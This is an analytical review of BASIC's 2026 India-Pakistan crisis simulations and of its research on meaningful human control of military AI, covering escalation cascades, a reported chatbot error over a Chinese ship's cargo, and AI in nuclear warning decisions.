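Participants in Manama had expected the habit of restraint to last. BASIC published the report in April 2025, the same month that gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and attacked targets there in early May, Pakistan retaliated, and a ceasefire followed within days. *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach* (Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues, 2026) calls the conflict the most destructive crisis between the two countries since they developed nuclear weapons in 1998.

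Mhairi McClafferty of BASIC interviewed former officials and nuclear experts from both countries about the crisis. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary of her findings, each side escalated deliberately and also misread the other, and together these made the crisis harder to control. Unlike in several earlier crises, army officers used the hotline between the two countries throughout, but the fighting still intensified quickly. The interviewees gave incompatible accounts of how the crisis started, escalated and ended. Each country may strike harder in the next crisis if it believes that doing so won this one.

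The commentaries BASIC published also differed by country. Arun Sahgal, a retired Indian brigadier, and Ambuj Sahu, a doctoral candidate, described India's use of missiles and drones as the subcontinent's first "non-contact war" and the start of a new Indian doctrine. Syed Imran-ul-Hassan, a Pakistani brigadier, warned that doctrines of limited war make the region less stable. The hotline is also poorly suited to long-range weapons. One participant in a later BASIC dialogue said it works for minor incidents on the ground, such as soldiers straying across the line that divides Kashmir, and that the air forces and navies need something similar.

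Neog wrote that controlling the information narrative had become paramount. Deepfakes of Indian and Pakistani officials circulated during the crisis, and Wheeler and colleagues cite misinformation as one reason it was difficult to navigate. This partly supports the survey, but a massacre started the crisis, and Wheeler and colleagues do not trace any military decision to a deepfake.

### Two simulated crises

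In February 2026 BASIC brought Indian and Pakistani participants to Bahrain for two simulations, each followed by a day of discussion. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, helped design them. The British government funded the simulations, as it had the survey. Each team had eight roles: a national leader, a defence minister, a senior military officer, a foreign minister, two diplomats and two ministers for intelligence and broadcasting. Wheeler and colleagues do not give the total number of participants.

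In the simulation, a country called Yellow resembles India and one called Purple resembles Pakistan. In August 2028 an explosion kills many civilians in Yellow's capital. Yellow's intelligence service suspects Purple but is not sure, while Purple's own service finds no link to any state-backed group. Two weeks later Yellow bombs a suspected terrorist camp in Purple, and the players take over.

The players took part in four rounds, without knowing that the fourth would be the last. In each round a team could take six diplomatic, informational, military or economic actions, and BASIC staff decided the results. The two military officers could talk by hotline. Players could also approach other countries through BASIC staff, but no outside power would step in to end the crisis. The United States has often helped calm real crises between India and Pakistan, and BASIC wanted to see what the players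 would do without that help.

In the first game, participants played the country that resembled their own. Yellow called to say it had meant no harm to Purple as a state, and Purple answered that it would restore its sovereignty "come what may". Yellow then asked the country standing in for the United States to pass on a message, but Purple refused the call, struck Yellow's army bases and launched cyber attacks on its command and broadcasting networks. Yellow bombed another base, moved an aircraft carrier group towards a port and launched cyber attacks on power and transport systems. The game ended without a ceasefire after a last round in which Purple ignored the hotline, struck Yellow's command and surveillance systems, and announced plans to convene its nuclear command council.

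For the second game, BASIC had the Indians play Purple and the Pakistanis play Yellow to see whether this would help them understand the other side. Instead, they seem to have acted out their worst assumptions about it, and the crisis escalated further, even though the officers spoke by hotline in every round. Both sides bombed oil refineries and attacked power grids. Purple moved tactical nuclear weapons forward (the published table puts this in the second round and the text in the third) and set off a non-nuclear device whose electromagnetic pulse hit a major city. They agreed a ceasefire in the fourth round.

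Wheeler and colleagues suggest that the players had begun to fear the crisis itself more than the enemy. Some players said events were slipping out of control, but the remarks quoted from the final round are mostly about saving face. Purple's leader said his team had enough "to build a narrative of victory", and Yellow's officer thought both publics would be satisfied. Yellow also suspected a trap and considered one more strike before accepting.

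### How an escalation cascade works

Wheeler and colleagues observed the same two biases in both games. Each team saw its own actions as peaceful and defensive, and thought this was obvious. Each also assumed the opponent was acting in bad faith, so even a conciliatory offer looked like a trick. These biases helped produce what Wheeler and colleagues call an escalation cascade, in which deliberate and inadvertent escalation feed each other until the crisis reaches a point nobody intended.

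The clearest example comes from the start of the second game:

1. Purple struck a military base with missiles and drones to show that it would not accept Yellow's bombing. It telephoned Yellow to say that it did not want to go further.
2. Yellow saw only the attack. With little time left in the round, it chose several targets in reply, including an air base that housed nuclear-capable aircraft. Its players wanted to show strength, but BASIC's observers found no conscious decision to threaten Purple's nuclear forces.
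3. Purple concluded that Yellow was trying to destroy part of its nuclear arsenal. Its defence minister considered absorbing the loss, but the team chose to hit back before offering a ceasefire.
4. Purple attacked more bases and moved its tactical nuclear weapons forward as a warning. Yellow took this as nuclear adventurism, threatened massive retaliation and massed troops at the border.

The escalation was deliberate, because at every step a team knowingly used or threatened force. It was also inadvertent, because Yellow had not meant to cross a nuclear threshold and did not realise how its choice of target would look. Offers of peace failed because each team wanted to negotiate just after striking, when it felt strong and the other team felt it had to respond.

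The scenario did not mention AI, no team had an AI adviser, and none of the recorded moves used it. This omission is curious for a crisis set in 2028, given the survey's findings. The teams' technologies were missiles, drones, cyber and electronic attacks, and the electromagnetic pulse. Purple also leaked a false story to the BBC and Reuters that missile submarines from Red, the country standing in for China, were visiting a Purple port. This alarmed Yellow more than anything else in that round. The games therefore show that a cascade can happen without AI, but not whether AI would make one faster or more likely.

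### How much two games can prove

BASIC set up the games to produce escalation. The games opened with an air strike, BASIC staff added public pressure during the first round, and outside mediators could not resolve the crisis for the players. The games therefore cannot show how likely escalation is in a real crisis. The rules also excluded accidents, although Wheeler and colleagues include accidental escalation as a possible part of a cascade.

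The games are also hard to compare, because the second changed who played which country and how often the teams talked, and each version ran only once. Swapping roles may have made players more aggressive, or the second game may have had a more aggressive leader. BASIC staff sat with the teams and took notes. Their colleagues had already described both biases in the 2025 report, so the note-takers may have noticed what they expected to find. An online trial with younger Indian and Pakistani experts escalated in much the same way, which makes a fluke less likely, but the same people designed it.

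Speakers at a BASIC (2026) webinar in August discussed whether people would act as tough in a real crisis, with their careers and lives at risk, as in a simulation. Real danger might make leaders more careful, as Wheeler and colleagues believe it did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other about their fears. That comparison is also open to doubt, because *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) studied five crises between India and Pakistan and concluded that Cold War logic does not apply to them.

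The games are better evidence of how a misunderstanding can develop, because afterwards each team explained what it had meant by its moves and heard how the other had interpreted them. Historians of real crises rarely get both accounts within a day. The strike on the air base is a believable mistake that rational players could make.

### Six recommendations

The discussions in Bahrain led to six recommendations for India and Pakistan:

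1. Train officials to communicate with empathy. Before sending a message, they would use a checklist to explain why they consider an action defensive, admit that it may not look that way, and ask how the other side sees it.
2. Set up hotlines between national leaders, between national security advisers, and between the air forces and navies. The officers on the present hotline have no authority to agree a ceasefire.
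3. Calm public debate by reviving a 1950 press code against warmongering, supporting independent fact-checkers and agreeing not to spread deepfakes.
4. Study past crises together, with people who managed them, and look for an account that both sides can accept.
5. Hold more unofficial meetings, include younger experts, and write a shared dictionary of terms such as "restraint".
6. Update military agreements. The two countries would give notice of hypersonic and cruise missile tests, ban cyber attacks on nuclear facilities and command systems, agree rules for encounters at sea and restore the Indus Waters Treaty.

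Players in the second game talked constantly and still escalated, which supports prioritising the content of messages over new telephone lines. Purple's leader considered meeting his opponent in person but decided against it because there was too little trust. A leaders' hotline might go unused for the same reason. Speakers at the webinar asked whether a shared dictionary would remove some of the ambiguity that deterrence relies on.

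None of the six recommendations explicitly protects bases that house nuclear-capable aircraft, even though Yellow's strike on the air base did more than any other move to bring nuclear weapons into the crisis. Wheeler and colleagues plan to study whether their proposals would have changed the outcome. BASIC could test this by running the same scenario several times, giving only some of the teams the checklist or a leaders' hotline.

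## Human control of military AI

The simulated crises in Bahrain included no AI advisers. BASIC studied AI advice separately, in its first project devoted entirely to AI. The project is about how people can stay in control of military decisions that machines help them make. It covers military decisions in general, and BASIC does not mention nuclear weapons in its announcement of the project or its summary of the results, so applying the results to nuclear risk takes some extra steps.

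### The Canadian project

Canada gave BASIC $49,563 for work between September 2025 and October 2026, according to *Exploring Best Practices for the Responsible Military Use of AI*, a public grant record from the Department of National Defence. The department wanted practices that Canada and its allies could adopt, and it also asked how military AI affects climate change and diversity and inclusion.

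BASIC announced in *Exploring Best Practices for the Responsible Military Use of AI* that the project would compare Canada's approach with those of "key partners", which it did not name. The project was about human-machine interaction, meaning how people supervise and understand an AI system and remain responsible for the decisions they make with its help. BASIC warned that when time is short and facts are uncertain, this interaction can magnify errors, blur responsibility and cause unintended escalation.

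A machine's error grows when people pass it on as though they had checked it. *Losing the Loop*, an analysis from INSS at the US National Defense University, argues that AI already partly determines a decision by ranking and framing what the human sees. As systems become more autonomous, designers, commanders and operators share authority, and it becomes harder to say who is responsible for the outcome. A software error can lead to escalation because the other side sees only the action and cannot know that an error caused it.

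### What "meaningful" adds

Armed forces often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that an AI system may recommend an action but a person must approve it. The promise does not specify what that person knows or has time to do. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an article from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says the phrase creates "a false sense of security".

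Meaningful human control is a stricter requirement, under which people must understand what a military AI system does or recommends and have real influence over it. Ingvild Bode, who studies military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, wrote in a paper for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) that several international initiatives now recognise the need for sufficient human control over the use of force. She also found an implicit basis for this need in international law, which requires that someone be accountable. Governments that agree on this principle can still disagree about how much control is sufficient.

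### An officer with four minutes

Suppose an officer at a missile warning centre receives a launch report from an AI system that combines satellite and radar data. The report includes a score of 97% for how closely the data match a launch. She has four minutes to confirm or reject the warning before it goes to the national leader. Her screen shows the score and a short explanation but not the raw data, and she has no other sensor to consult.

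The screen shows 97% whether the attack is real or the software has mistaken sunlight on clouds for a rocket's exhaust. The officer has the authority to reject the warning, but she can't tell from the screen when she should. Confirming every such warning would only add a delay, and rejecting every one would make the system useless.

She may still have her own view of how likely an attack is. Suppose the system never misses an attack and gives one false alarm a year, and the chance of a surprise attack in a quiet year is one in a thousand. Then only about one alarm in a thousand is real, despite the 97% on the screen. But if, in a crisis, the chance of an attack today is one in a hundred and the chance of a false alarm today is one in 365, an alarm is almost 80% likely to be real. These figures are invented, but they show that how far the officer should trust an alarm depends heavily on how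 likely she thought an attack was beforehand. If AI also wrote the intelligence summary that convinced her the day was dangerous, she has no independent way left to check the alarm.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided not to report an apparent American missile launch to his superiors, correctly judging it a false alarm. He doubted the computer because it showed only a handful of missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. Petrov controlled the decision because he knew something about nuclear war that the warning system did not account for.

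### The ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

A case from the 2026 war with Iran shows how an AI error can pass through several people. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account, in which an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

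Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war", and could not establish what the ship was really carrying. AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) that US Central Command had not immediately responded to its questions.

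Humans were in the loop throughout. Those who read only the finished report had little reason to doubt it, because it looked like any other. The officials who stopped the operation had access to the original intelligence and enough time to read it, whereas the warning officer has neither the access nor the time.

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts were failing to question their data long before AI. She thought AI made it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from. Keating called the incident a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated information too much and overlook problems the system has not flagged. That is plausible, but he also noted that CNN had not reported exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. Ordinary carelessness could explain much of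 the incident.

Having many decisions to make can also create time pressure. On the first day of the Iran war, US forces struck 1,000 targets with the help of Maven, an AI command system made by Palantir. That averages about one target every 90 seconds, although many teams can review targets at once. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children, probably because of outdated data. Maven's role in that strike is still unclear. Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation. This may catch some errors, but the system is checking its own work.

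### Control in proportion to risk

BASIC published the project's results in the second half of 2026 as *Governing Military AI: Designing Meaningful Human Control in AI-Enabled Decision-Making*. The report draws on 32 semi-structured interviews. In its summary, BASIC asks whether being "looped in" is enough for a person to exercise proper judgement and control. It argues for a "context-sensitive and risk-proportionate" approach to human-machine interaction.

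The interviewees came from 14 countries, an average of just over two per country. That is enough to collect practices and concerns from a range of places, but not enough to establish how any one country's armed forces use AI.

The principle could allow an officer to accept an AI system's plan for delivering spare parts after a quick look, but require a second source and a named person who can explain the choice for a proposed air strike. This has an advantage over a single rule for all decisions, because people who must sign off hundreds of trivial recommendations soon learn to approve them without reading, and may then do the same with important ones.

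The most dangerous decisions often allow the least time. A warning of nuclear attack needs more scrutiny than any other military message, but nobody can give the officer an extra hour. Most of her control would have to come from choices made earlier. Her government could give her a separate sensor and a screen that shows the raw data, train her with false alarms, or adopt a policy of not launching until a nuclear explosion has confirmed the attack. That policy would help most, because less would depend on her four minutes, but governments that fear losing their missiles on the ground may refuse it.

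Moving control to an earlier stage can also worsen the blurring of responsibility that BASIC warned about. If the designers of a warning system decide which signals the officer sees, they share responsibility for her mistake. Someone would have to record who made each choice and who accepted the remaining risk.

Variation can also become an excuse for weak checks. According to CNN reporting relayed by Schuler, US military and intelligence organisations already use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The false report about the ship came out of that arrangement. BASIC wants checks to vary with risk rather than with each office's preference, which requires a common way of measuring risk. Some decisions could also have a fixed minimum level of control. In 2024 the United States and China jointly said that AI should not have the authority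 to launch nuclear weapons, and a rule like that can coexist with flexible control over everything else.

### Is a human in the loop enough for nuclear decisions?

Canada has no nuclear weapons, but its officers help run NORAD, the joint command with the United States that watches for missile attacks on North America. The example of the warning officer is therefore relevant to BASIC's funder. According to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026), Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said in October 2026 that AI was taking on military tasks at the expense of human judgement, including in the nuclear domain.

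The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, has studied nuclear decisions directly. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) started from a concern among NTI's scientific advisers that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because technology can corrupt the information the human relies on. They interviewed 32 experts in nuclear security and technology, who did not vote on this concern. The paper describes a range of answers without claiming a consensus.

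Several interviewees shared Favaro's worry about distorted information and feared that a president could make "good decisions based on bad information". One noted that a leader who receives a warning must choose quickly from options that others prepared in advance. Another worried that an AI-written briefing could look so polished that the president would assume subordinates had already examined it. The report about the Chinese ship later misled people at a lower level in much the same way.

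An adversary could also target the people who operate the weapons, which a rule about who approves a launch would not prevent. Data from their phones and apps may reveal who they are and what worries them, and AI could use it to send thousands of them individual messages meant to deceive, blackmail or distract. One interviewee described attacks prepared over years that could cut a country's ability to retaliate by 10% or more.

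The interviewees also thought AI could compare data from many sensors and reduce false warnings, which would give leaders more confidence and perhaps more time. Shaw and colleagues suggest having several different models vote on whether an attack is under way. If three models each raise a false alarm in 1% of cases, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong in about 0.03%. But no large nuclear attack has happened, so developers would have to train the models partly on simulated ones. Models trained on the same simulations may make the same mistakes, in which case three models would be little more reliable than one.

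Most of these dangers are scenarios that experts consider possible, but nobody has shown how likely they are. They still support BASIC's doubt that keeping a human in the loop is enough, and they suggest that better human-machine interaction is not enough either. An officer who understands her system perfectly and has time to question it can still reach the wrong answer if someone falsified the data before the system received it. For nuclear decisions, protecting and cross-checking the sources of information matters at least as much as the design of the interface.

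### What BASIC adds

Much of BASIC's position was already familiar. Nadibaidze and Bode (2025) worked with stakeholders on ways to govern military AI "from the bottom up", for a Danish project called AutoPractices. The first theme in their *Map of Practices* is that AI systems should not replace human decision-making, especially on the use of force. BASIC also asks what the human who remains in the process can actually do.

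Sensitivity to context also has a precedent. In *Responsible by Design*, GC REAIM, a global commission on military AI, had already called for "context-specific approaches" to designing, testing and deploying the technology. Matching control to risk is the more useful half of BASIC's formula, although the European Union's AI Act already does something similar for civilian systems.

BASIC's experience with nuclear crises could make that half more precise. In its second simulation, Yellow struck an air base that housed nuclear-capable aircraft. A military lawyer judging the risk of an air strike would look at the likely harm to civilians, so an isolated air base may seem a fairly safe target. An AI system that recommended striking the base in the simulation would need close human scrutiny because of the aircraft there, even if it had identified the base correctly and predicted no civilian deaths.
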